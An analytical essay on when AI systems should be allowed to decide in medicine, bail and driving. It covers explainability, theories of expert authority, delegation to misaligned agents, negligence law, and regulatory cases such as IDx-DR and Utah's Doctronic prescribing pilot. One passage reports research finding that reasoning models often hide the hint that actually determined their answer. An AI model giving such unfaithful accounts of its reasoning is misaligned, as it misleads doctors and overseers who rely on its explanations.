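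In the 1990s, researchers trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One system, which used rules that people could read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues later explained that asthmatic patients had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment, and it could not have seen this problem from a good score on past patients.

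Patients also need to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest it. If a robot refuses a man a transplant because his record wrongly lists his sister's stroke, he can easily correct the record, but only if he learns that the stroke was the reason. A recommendation can also contain a judgement about values, such as how much pain is worth an extra month of life. Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque system would hide such judgements from patients. Durán and Jongsma propose that the system list several suitable treatments, with their risks, so that patients can choose without knowing how the system works. This is a good solution when there is time to choose.

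After the robot makes a mistake, an explanation helps the hospital find others like it. The hospital can learn very little from a single wrong dose alone. But if it finds out that the robot read a weight in pounds as kilograms, by the end of the day it can check every other patient whose notes give a weight in pounds.

The benefits of explanations may justify choosing a less accurate robot. Suppose a hospital can choose between an opaque robot that gets 90 in 100 cases right and an explainable one that gets 87 right. The explainable robot is better if its explanations let doctors correct at least four more mistakes per 100 cases than they introduce. In an emergency, nobody has time to read explanations, so the opaque robot would usually be the better choice.

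An explanation is useful for these purposes only if it is true. Language models readily give reasons for their answers, but those reasons may omit what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a hint at the answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, and human experts can be wrong about their own reasons too. But a fluent but false explanation could be worse than none, because it might reassure the doctor in the ten cases where she ought to be worried.

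A hospital can test a robot's stated reasons without seeing inside it. Suppose the robot says it ruled out a clot because the patient doesn't take the contraceptive pill. The hospital can change that entry and run the case again. If the answer stays the same when this is done for many patients, that was probably not the reason.

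## Does doing a task better give a right to decide?

A good record can give a doctor reason to believe the robot's diagnosis. Concluding that the robot may decide what happens to the patient is a further step, which Millar and Kerr take very quickly.

In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" By authority, he means the moral power to require or forbid actions by commanding people. Somebody can know better than anyone else what ought to be done and still lack that power.

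Estlund was writing about governments. Suppose one religion is true, so its leaders know best how the state should act. Few people would conclude that those leaders may rule over atheists, who don't believe the leaders know best. In Estlund's view, a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Objections from the crazy and the vicious don't count, but a qualified view can still be false.

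In a 2006 exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound, Estlund accepted that some bosses are legitimate, but denied that "because I know best" is enough to make someone a legitimate boss. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that knowing best is a much better answer than "because there are more of us".

Estlund doesn't think numbers or fairness are enough to give a right to decide either. If only fairness mattered, a country could replace elections with coin tosses, which treat citizens equally because none of them has any influence on the result. Estlund's model is the jury. A jailer may not free a convicted prisoner he believes is innocent, even if he is right. The verdict binds him partly because trials are better than chance at finding the guilty, but his own opinion would bind nobody, even if he were a better judge than the jury.

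Estlund argues that democratic laws have authority because democracy is the most accurate of the generally acceptable procedures. If reasonable people could accept either a judge or an algorithm for deciding bail, and the algorithm were more accurate, the same reasoning would favour the algorithm.

The objection is also weaker for a hospital than for a parliament. A hospital's power over its patients comes from their permission to treat them, not from owning a good robot. Millar and Kerr can be read as telling people how to use a right to decide that they already have. The fallacy becomes a serious problem when nobody gave permission, or when the permission doesn't cover a robot.

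### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz, whose idea of preemption came up earlier, gives an account of authority that is more favorable to experts. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, illustrates it with two farmers who agree to divide a field fairly but disagree about what is fair. They ask an arbitrator, who draws a line, and they accept it. Telling them only to divide the field fairly would not have helped, because they already agreed on that.

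Raz calls this the service conception of authority. *The Service Conception* sets out two of its conditions:

1. People act better on the reasons they already have if they try to follow the authority than if they don't.
2. On this matter, it is more important to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself.

The first condition is close to Millar and Kerr's argument. A doctor already has reason to find blood clots, and she will find more of them by following the robot.

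But suppose your neighbour would manage your savings better than you do. You might be foolish to ignore her advice, but she still can't order you to sell your shares. The philosopher Stephen Darwall has objected that Raz doesn't separate expertise from authority clearly enough. The second condition only partly answers this, because many people care more about having money than about choosing their own shares, and the neighbour has no right to command them either. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz discusses a related criticism, that political authority needs some special bond between rulers and ruled, and considers whether consent could provide it.

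### A scan, a last treatment and a bail hearing

Reading a scan is the easy case, and it meets both of Raz's conditions. The patient and the doctor both want to know whether there is a clot, and few patients would value having a person read the scan over getting the right answer. Estlund's objection has little force if the patient agreed to let the robot read the scan, especially since the reading doesn't oblige the patient to accept any treatment.

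Suppose a woman with advanced cancer can take a drug that would probably give her eight months to live instead of five, with most of the extra time spent in hospital. The robot may predict both figures better than her oncologist, and may even predict which choice she would regret less. But she should make this choice herself, so Raz's second condition fails however good the predictions are. Estlund says that in medicine generally, a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent.

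The answer could change if she were unconscious and had left no instructions, because someone else would have to guess what she would have wanted. A robot that had proved better than relatives at predicting patients' wishes would then have a much stronger claim to decide, though her husband might reasonably want a say too.

A bail algorithm may meet Raz's first condition for a judge but not for a defendant. A judge who wants to jail only defendants who would otherwise miss court might do this better by following an algorithm, as the New York bail study suggests. But the algorithm does not help a defendant in this way if it jails her when she would have come back to court. One could reply that she has a general reason to support an accurate bail system, but the same reply would justify almost any rule by experts.

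A defendant hasn't consented to the algorithm. If anyone may lock her up, it is because a legitimate legislature gave a court that power and the court gave her a hearing. A stranger who predicted her behaviour perfectly would have no right to detain her. The legislature could still give an algorithm a role in the hearing, but it would have to justify that role to defendants as well as to judges.

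### "Better" depends on what is counted

A robot is better only by some measure, and choosing the measure is often part of the decision. Imagine two robots that allocate intensive-care beds. Over a year, one saves 60 patients who live another 10 years on average, and the other saves 50 who live another 20. The first saves more lives, but the second saves more years of life (1,000 instead of 600). Medical data can't show which robot is better, because that depends on whether a hospital should favour the young.

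The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a program that some American states used to score how likely defendants and prisoners were to reoffend. As Danaher recounts, journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that it produced more false alarms for black defendants than for white ones. The program's makers responded, and academics who joined the debate showed that a score generally can't meet every reasonable standard of fairness at once.

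Some invented figures show why. Suppose that people in group A are more likely than people in group B to be arrested again:

| Per 100 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and arrested again | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged but not arrested again | 20 | 8 |

In both groups, 60 per cent of the flags are correct, and the program catches 60 per cent of the people who are arrested again. By those two standards it treats the groups alike. But of the 50 people in group A who are not arrested again, the program flags 20, or 40 per cent. In group B it flags 8 out of 80, or 10 per cent. A court could make these false alarm rates equal by changing the thresholds, but then either a flag would mean a different level of risk in each group, or the program would miss a larger share of one group's future arrests.

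Defenders of algorithms say that having this conflict in the open is an advantage, since judges make the same trade-offs without telling anyone. That advantage depends on somebody publishing the figures. Danaher thinks designers could also build systems that hide how they balance competing values, and that this would sometimes be preferable. That seems hard to justify for bail, where the defendant has an interest in knowing which standard of fairness led to her being jailed.

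The same problem arises when a hospital combines the results of all its patients. Berz warns that an overall improvement can hide extra mistakes among racial minorities or people with rare conditions, and argues that negligence law concerns the particular patient, not the average one. A hospital could account for those patients, for instance by refusing any robot that makes a group of patients worse off, but it would then sometimes have to turn down the robot with the best average results.

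### Delegating to an agent with different aims

A hospital may have a robot trained to meet a different measure from the one its doctors care about. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls such an agent misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those of the person who delegates to it. The paper's model weighs misalignment against two possible advantages, accuracy (how close the agent's beliefs are to the truth) and reach (which decisions and options it has access to).

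In one of their examples, Alice can open a box or leave it shut. If she opens it, she gets −5, 3 or 8, each with the same probability. The average is 2, so she always opens it. Bob knows more, because he can look into another box and rule out one of the three amounts. But he also has different aims. Half the time opening the box is worth 4 more to him than to Alice, and half the time it is worth 3 less, so he is sometimes too keen to open it and sometimes too reluctant. Alice's average winnings work out like this:

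| Who decides | Alice's average winnings |
|---|---|
| Alice | 2.00 |
| Bob, if he had the same aims as Alice | 2.33 |
| Bob, with his own aims | 1.92 |

Bob's knowledge gains Alice 0.33, but his different aims lose her 0.42, so she should decide for herself. If his aims were a little closer to hers, or he could see a little more, she should let him decide.

In a second example, Bob has the same beliefs and aims as Alice but more reach. Alice will face one of three boxes at random. One averages 2, another averages zero, and she should leave the third shut, so she can expect 0.67. Bob will face one of five boxes at random, those three plus two that average 2.5 and 5, so he can expect 1.90. Even if he kept 1 for himself each time, Alice would do better by delegating to him. A robot that watches every bed at night has this kind of advantage, because it can act when no doctor is in the room.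 But reach also increases the damage a misaligned agent can do, for example if it has access to the hospital's bank account.

Herrmann and colleagues find it much harder to justify letting an agent decide everything. Suppose Alice learns exactly what Bob believes and wants, and she would still rank two actions differently from him. She would lose by letting him choose between them, and a promise to accept his decision on any problem would include that choice. General delegation therefore requires almost perfect agreement about values, along with what the paper calls total trust. Total trust means that if Alice learns that Bob expects any quantity to be at least t, she must expect it to be at least t too.

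Delegation within one context can work even with a much worse agent. Imagine Alice will be offered a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. She thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent. Her forecaster always knows whether it will rain, but is so timid that he puts the chance at 60 per cent when it will and 40 per cent when it won't. If the ticket costs between 40 and 60 cents, she gains by letting him decide whether to buy it. At any other price, he does what she would have done anyway. She can't lose by delegating this decision, although she knows his probabilities are wrong.

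A hospital might have a robot that gives too much weight to saving money. The hospital could safely let it choose between two antibiotics that cost the same, but not let it decide when to send patients home.

The model assumes that everyone maximises expected utility and that Alice can put probabilities on Bob's aims. Hospitals seldom know that much about a robot. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn by delegating repeatedly and watching the results, but they accept that trial and error is less suitable when the stakes are high. The model also assumes that only Alice gains or loses from her choice. In a bail hearing, the court delegates but the defendant goes to jail, so the court could find delegation worthwhile by its own standards without answering Estlund's objection.

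### How legislatures limit expert agencies

Legislatures already hand decisions to people who know more than they do. An American environmental or financial agency understands its field better than the Congress that created it or the courts that review its decisions. It may also drift from its original purpose, for example because the industry it regulates gains influence over it. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to the law on such agencies for rules about letting AI systems help govern AI.

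When Congress delegates decisions to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency rather than tell it to do whatever it thinks best, and it must be especially explicit about questions of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might likewise keep or closely supervise some decisions, such as how much risk from AI is too much and when armies may use autonomous AI. A bail law could similarly limit a system to predicting missed court dates and forbid it to use a defendant's address.

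Courts often can't tell whether an agency got the science right, so they check how it reached its decision. They ask whether it considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons, not ones it made up afterwards. Agencies must also announce proposed rules and let the public comment, partly because the people affected may know something the experts don't. Caputo wants AI systems that make governance decisions to consider public comments too.

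Caputo also thinks it is often sensible to rely on experts, since Congress couldn't do all the agencies' work itself. One of the paper's examples is deciding how capable a new AI system must be before the company should test it thoroughly for dangers. An AI could do the research and propose a threshold, which an accountable person could accept or reject.

The comparison is most useful for limits that an outsider can check, such as a list of permitted questions. It is weaker for the reasons behind decisions. Caputo hopes that tools for looking inside AI systems will eventually show more about their real reasons than courts can learn about an agency's. But models' explanations can leave out what actually determined their answers, and a judge who doubts an agency's explanation can at least look through its emails. Officials also worry that Congress will cut their agency's budget, a threat that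 probably wouldn't affect a program. Caputo presents the comparison as preliminary.

### What would a reasonable robot have done?

When a doctor's mistake injures a patient, a court asks whether the doctor met the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor would have done. Millar and Kerr doubt that a court could judge an expert robot the same way, because its decision would be difficult to explain and there is no established standard for a "reasonable robot".

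Product liability law is a poor fit for a robot without a defect, and Millar and Kerr don't think the law on agents who exceed their authority fits either. That law suits a program that buys something its owner never asked for, but the hospital wanted this robot to make this kind of decision. Millar and Kerr don't conclude that engineers should always have to build robots that can explain themselves in court, because such a rule could keep useful robots from patients.

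If a court held the robot to a competent doctor's standard, a hospital could save money by leaving the doctor in charge, even though the doctor makes more mistakes. In the earlier example of a hundred cases, the robot gets seven wrong that the doctor would have got right, and the hospital would have to compensate those seven patients. If the doctor decides instead, 27 patients do badly whom only the robot would have treated correctly. But the hospital may owe them nothing, because the doctor made the sort of mistakes that competent doctors make.

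It seems better to assess the hospital's choice to use the robot. A judge can determine whether anybody had tested it on patients like this one, whether the hospital was still checking its results, and whether the staff knew when to stop it, without understanding how the robot reached its diagnosis.

### Could negligence law require hospitals to use the robot?

Froomkin and colleagues expect existing American malpractice law to make machine-learning systems the standard of care once they are demonstrably better than physicians at diagnosis, so that a hospital without one would be negligent. They fear that this would lead to diagnosis by machines alone, so they want to change the rules to keep physicians involved.

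A formula by the American judge Learned Hand shows how such a duty could arise. It treats people as negligent if they fail to take a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a robot costs £5 a scan and would prevent one missed tumour in every 2,000 scans, and a missed tumour does £100,000 worth of harm. The expected harm is then £50 a scan, ten times the cost of the robot, so a hospital that did without it would be negligent.

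Berz, writing in 2026 mainly about English law, disagrees that better statistics are enough. The Hand formula isn't part of English law, although English courts weigh similar considerations. Under *Bolam* (1957), doctors aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must stand up to logic. Berz points out that a particular doctor may be better than average, and argues that an opaque system doesn't give anybody the probability of harm to a particular patient. The second argument seems weaker, since nobody has that figure for the doctor either.

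Berz argues that doctors have a duty to use a system only if regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information to judge when it applies. A doctor who then doesn't use it should have to explain why, and "mere unease" would not be a good enough reason. A duty to follow a particular recommendation would also require the doctor to be able to understand, in medical terms, why the system made it.

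Berz and Froomkin and colleagues agree more about where the law could end up than about what would take it there. Courts already have some precedent for such a duty. Berz cites *Marriott*, a 1999 case, as an example of judges being willing to question a doctor's failure to use available diagnostic technology when there was a small chance of serious harm. But Berz's three conditions are a proposal for how courts should treat AI, based on cases about human doctors. The European Union planned a directive on AI liability but has since withdrawn it.

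A duty to use a robot wouldn't give it the right to decide. A doctor can be negligent for not ordering a blood test, but the doctor still chooses the treatment. Berz wants the clinician to keep making the decisions and to remain legally accountable for them.

### Are some gaps in responsibility welcome?

Many writers worry that autonomous machines will cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The legal scholar John Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome this lack of responsibility. Suppose a doctor has a duty to help two patients, aged 50 and 80, but can save only one. Whichever she saves, she fails the other, and she may feel guilty for years. Danaher calls such choices tragic because neither duty simply cancels the other.

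People can pretend that a tragic choice was easy, take responsibility for it, or pass it to somebody else. Passing it on can just move the distress, as it did when Facebook hired people to look at disturbing posts so that its users wouldn't have to. Danaher assumes that a machine doesn't suffer. If it makes the choice and we don't look for somebody to blame, nobody has to carry the burden.

Tossing a coin would also spare the doctor from having to choose, and Danaher accepts that lotteries are sometimes the right answer. But a health service that has to divide its budget among hundreds of treatments needs a way to compare them, which a lottery doesn't provide.

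The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that managers who let a machine divide the budget remain as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing an arbitrator differs from making the arbitrator's decision, and that people can choose one blamelessly whatever the decision's outcome. He also doubts that anyone should be blamed for the result of a tragic choice, whether or not a machine is involved.

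Danaher is right that we blame people too readily for impossible choices. But he also says that we should delegate only when we are confident that the machine deals properly with the moral conflict. That confidence requires somebody to have examined how the machine weighs an older patient's life against a younger one's, and approved it. That person has made much of the tragic choice in advance. If nobody examined it, the managers deserve blame for their carelessness.

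The argument also covers fewer decisions than it may seem to. Missing a tumour on a scan is a mistake rather than a tragic choice, because there was a right answer. Danaher himself warns that companies may use complicated machines to avoid responsibility for harm they could have prevented.

Danaher suggests that a social insurance fund could compensate people harmed by a delegated decision without anyone having to prove who was at fault. Victims could then be paid even when no one is to blame, such as when a robot injures a patient although the hospital chose and monitored it carefully. The fund would be less help to a family who wanted to know why the injury happened.

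### Consent, liability and appeal

Patients can give a hospital permission to let a robot decide, which would largely answer Estlund's objection in medicine, but they have to know what they are agreeing to. Berz argues that patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their care, especially when it largely replaces a doctor's judgement. If a hospital knows that the system does worse for patients like the one being treated, English law may require it to tell that patient.

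Consent also requires having an alternative. Estlund points out that agreement under threat has no moral force. A patient whose only hospital offers the robot or nothing isn't under quite that kind of threat, but a signed consent form is weak evidence of what the patient wanted. Millar and Kerr's argument is strongest in emergencies, where an unconscious patient can't consent.

Making whoever delegates the decision pay for the harm would work even for that patient. Suppose a hospital had to compensate every patient harmed by a wrong decision, whether a doctor or a robot made it. In the example, it would pay 10 patients in a hundred if the robot decided and 30 if the doctor did, so it would have a financial reason to use the robot and to keep checking that it was still better than the doctor. The hospital could share the cost with the supplier by contract, and the patient wouldn't have to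 work out which of them was to blame. But hospitals would pay for many honest mistakes that they don't pay for now, and might avoid difficult patients.

Money is a poor remedy for a defendant who has lost her job while waiting in jail. She needs to know which facts counted against her, and she needs a quick appeal to somebody who can release her. Limiting the appeal to checkable facts that the system lacked or got wrong would avoid bringing back the bad overrides that many judges make.

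Appeals would also show the court some of the system's mistakes, but only those that hurt defendants, because nobody appeals against being released. A court that corrected its algorithm only in response to successful appeals would gradually make it more lenient, whether or not it had been too strict.

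## What evidence have regulators accepted for decisions made without a person?

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a program that tells people with diabetes whether they need to see an eye specialist, without a doctor looking at the pictures of their eyes. It was the first AI system the agency had authorised to make a diagnosis on its own. Since then, American states have let cars carry passengers without a driver, Utah has begun a trial in which a chatbot may eventually renew prescriptions unsupervised, and an arbitration body has started using an AI system for construction disputes. The evidence behind these decisions varies widely. In Utah and in arbitration, a person still has to approve the result.

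### A test for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, systematic screening prevents 95 per cent of the vision loss, but specialists are scarce and many patients never see one. To use IDx-DR, the system the FDA authorised, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes and upload the pictures. The software reports either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see a specialist, or that it hasn't and the patient should be tested again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

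*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial whose evidence the FDA accepted. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics, and set their targets in advance. The system had to detect retinopathy in more than 85 per cent of the people who had it (sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5 per cent of the people who didn't (specificity). It achieved 87.2 and 90.7 per cent. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be below the target.

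Among 1,000 people like those in the trial, about 238 would have more than mild retinopathy. The system would refer 208 of them to a specialist and miss 30, and it would refer another 71 people unnecessarily. About one in 24 of the patients advised to return in a year would already have more than mild retinopathy.

The researchers compared the system's results with those of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, which worked from more detailed images than the clinics' own. They didn't measure how well eye doctors would have done with the same patients, so the trial doesn't show that IDx-DR is better than the average human expert, as Millar and Kerr's definition of an expert robot requires. The FDA accepted evidence that the system met a fixed standard. Such a standard is sensible when patients would otherwise have no examination, but meeting it would be a poor reason to replace a specialist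 who already examines every patient.

The permission is narrow. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018) restricts the system to adults with diabetes who haven't been diagnosed with retinopathy. The agency's announcement also warned against using it on pregnant patients, because retinopathy can progress very fast during pregnancy. The software doesn't choose a treatment or look for other eye diseases, so a patient who is going blind from glaucoma could still get a negative result.

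The 2018 decision also created a new category of device. This made the process easier for later makers, who could seek clearance by showing that their product was equivalent to one already on the market. A competitor, EyeArt, received clearance in 2020. When the makers of IDx-DR updated its software, they tested the new version on data from the original trial, according to FDA records republished by Innolitics (2022). On 850 of those patients, it had a sensitivity of 87.69 per cent and a specificity of 90.07 per cent.

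The company's later system uses a handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina, so researchers tested it on new patients at eight American clinics. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes this study, which the company paid for, as preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan beforehand. But they began enrolling patients on 3 March 2023 and registered the plan on 29 March. The FDA had advised on the study's design and targets, which is some protection against researchers choosing convenient targets later. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three trials of a rival system on more than 1,200 patients, again with expert readers as the standard.

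The maker of IDx-DR says more than 1,000 clinics have installed it. The company also accepts liability for the system's mistakes by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy with the power to suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose prescription-renewal chatbot went live in January 2026. A patient proves their identity, photographs a pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The system checks a national pharmacy database, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

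Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy gets it.
2. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

In the first phase the doctor still decides, as in the surgery where no prescription goes to the pharmacy without a doctor's signature. The AI would get authority to decide only in the second phase.

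Doctronic compared its AI with doctors on 500 urgent-care consultations, and reported that the leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2 per cent. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. State officials told Medical Economics (2026) that this comparison informed their decision to let the AI start renewing prescriptions. But urgent care mostly involves new complaints, such as a sore throat, whereas a renewal depends on whether a drug that suited someone last year still suits them.

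The agreement also lists what the company must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI. The office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it must approve any safety benchmarks and that it publishes the agreement so that the public can see the standard, but the agreement doesn't state how often doctors must agree with the AI before the company can move to the next phase. Even if the AI made no serious mistakes with the 250 patients in the first phase, the true rate could still be as high as one in 83, by the rule of three.

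The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages, which come to this for every 1,000 requests:

| | AI recommended renewal | AI passed the request to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor agreed | 655 | 193 |
| Doctor wanted more information | 65 | – |
| Doctor thought the AI too cautious | – | 87 |

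In the third phase, all 720 recommended renewals would go straight to the pharmacy. Doctors would check a random 5 to 10 per cent, including between three and seven of the 65 that a doctor would have questioned, but the patient might already have taken the pills. Most of the 65 may be harmless. The office wrote in its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that none of the disagreements reported by then carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office also had no robust evidence yet that the system helped patients.

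Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a more favourable figure, with at least one of two doctors approving the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. The second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. If nobody rechecked the ones the first had approved, the second review could only raise the figure. A fairer test would have both doctors review every case. Better evidence comes from *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, in which officials say that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on what the chatbot had gathered. If it never asked a patient about her fainting spells, two doctors could read the same transcript and both wrongly agree with the AI. The state has since started an independent review.

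Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the programme, which they had heard about only after it started. They argued that a doctor must reassess the patient at each refill, or the patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The American College of Physicians (2026) made the stronger criticism that agreement with doctors doesn't by itself show that a system is safe. It wants independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses refills, or does worse for some groups of patients.

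The board's letter describes how doctors should handle refills, but the state AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes a common practice in which a doctor covering for a colleague approves a queue of requests after limited review. Utah's pharmacists can already give a patient an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. If these are the realistic alternatives, a chatbot that asks every patient about side effects may well be an improvement. The office also acknowledged that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the chatbot handles. Neither the board nor the office had counted the mistakes in ordinary refills, so the trial still lacks its most important comparison.

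The list of about 190 drugs has changed under criticism. It excludes controlled drugs, injections, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the office, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the office proposed in the same memorandum to require a recent blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic that was on the list. It also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and requiring questions about bleeding before any renewal of three blood-thinning drugs. One drug has since come off the list.

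The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The company had bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI, but these terms could leave patients unsure what the insurance was for.

Seven months after the launch, the trial was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10 per cent of cases in the second phase, although the agreement requires doctors to review every case. The office's decision on whether to enforce that requirement will show how reliable the phases are as a safeguard. The FDA, which regulates medical software, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah has also approved a second company's narrower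 trial for psychiatric drugs, and officials have told the medical board that they have about 40 new proposals to evaluate.

### Driverless cars in Britain and America

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads become safer than they would be without these vehicles. The careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, and resembles the test British courts already use for careless driving.

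The government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if the vehicle can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to take over. A company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives itself, but not for other offences, such as failing to insure it. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and a company that hides safety information commits an offence.

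The Act doesn't define "careful and competent" driving by a number of crashes. Somebody still has to decide how many miles a company must drive, and whether a car meets the standard if it avoids most human errors but occasionally makes one that no person would. This standard is the most carefully worded in any of these cases, but it has had the least use. In 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

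American regulators have far more experience but apply a less demanding test. Federal law, unlike the British authorisation scheme, does not require an official to judge first how well a system drives. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. Companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can investigate defects and order recalls.

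States decide who may drive on their roads. In California, a company applies first to test self-driving vehicles with a safety driver, then to test without one, and then to offer the vehicles to the public. It needs separate permission to charge passengers. To get the permit to offer the vehicles to the public, the company must certify that it has tested them and is satisfied that they are safe. The state can refuse, but its rules don't set a required crash rate or require the vehicles to outperform human drivers. Most of the evidence comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers came after the company had permission to operate.

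In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a Waymo rival owned by General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. The state's power to withdraw permission worked, but it depended on officials finding out what had happened, and Cruise controlled the video.

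Supporters of the American approach can answer that nobody could have collected 127 million driverless miles without letting the cars onto the road. This is a good argument for releasing a few cars at a time, but a state could still say in advance what result would make it stop allowing them.

### An AI arbitrator whose awards a person signs

In arbitration, two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. The association developed the system using more than 1,500 past construction awards, and human arbitrators helped refine it. Both parties must agree to use it.

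The AI summarises each side's claims, and the parties can correct any misunderstandings. It then assesses the evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes where necessary and signs. The name "AI arbitrator" therefore overstates the system's role, and its launch shows little about what evidence would justify letting it decide alone.

The association is right to be careful about the signature, because American courts can overturn an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. An ordinary mistake about the facts usually isn't enough. A builder who loses an arbitration because the AI misread an invoice may have no remedy, whereas a driver can appeal against a parking fine. The human review adds very little if the arbitrator only checks that the draft is well written and doesn't read the invoice too.

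Past awards are also an awkward standard, because the arbitrators who made them may have been wrong. The parties' consent partly makes up for this, since two companies may reasonably prefer a quick, cheap answer to a perfect one, but that reason doesn't apply in a criminal court.

### What the handovers have in common

| Case | What the AI does | Evidence before release | Standard | What people still do |
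|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye test, US | Refers the patient or advises a retest in a year | Trial with 900 patients | Fixed accuracy targets, graded by a reading centre | Take the pictures, diagnose other diseases, treat |
| Prescriptions, Utah | Recommends renewals | 500 urgent-care cases | Agreement with doctors, no published pass mark | Approve every renewal in phase one |
| Cars, Britain | Drives | Test of safe and legal driving | A careful and competent driver | Answer for the car as a company |
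| Cars, California | Drives | Company's own tests, staged permits | Company is satisfied that the car is safe | Help stuck cars remotely, report crashes |
| Arbitration, US | Drafts an award | Development on past awards | The reviewing arbitrator's judgement | Review, change and sign the award |

All the tasks are narrow, even driving, which companies usually start in a few mapped cities. A system can therefore be tested on the kinds of cases it will get, but permission for one task isn't evidence about another. A clinic can't infer from the authorisation of an AI eye test, for example, whether to trust an AI with insulin doses.

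Utah and California release their systems in stages, and the eye test has in effect been released the same way, since each new version goes back to the FDA. Stages are useful only if a system can fail one. The eye test could have failed because the researchers had published beforehand the threshold it had to meet. Utah's chatbot has no such threshold, so its regulator could see the results first and then decide they were good enough.

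Regulators also need to hear about failures. Doctronic has to send monthly reports and disclose any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". But such harm is much easier to overlook than a car crash, because a patient who collapses after an unsuitable renewal will probably go to an emergency department, where staff may not connect the collapse with a chatbot. The state could find more of these cases by matching renewals with hospital records than by waiting for the company to hear of them.

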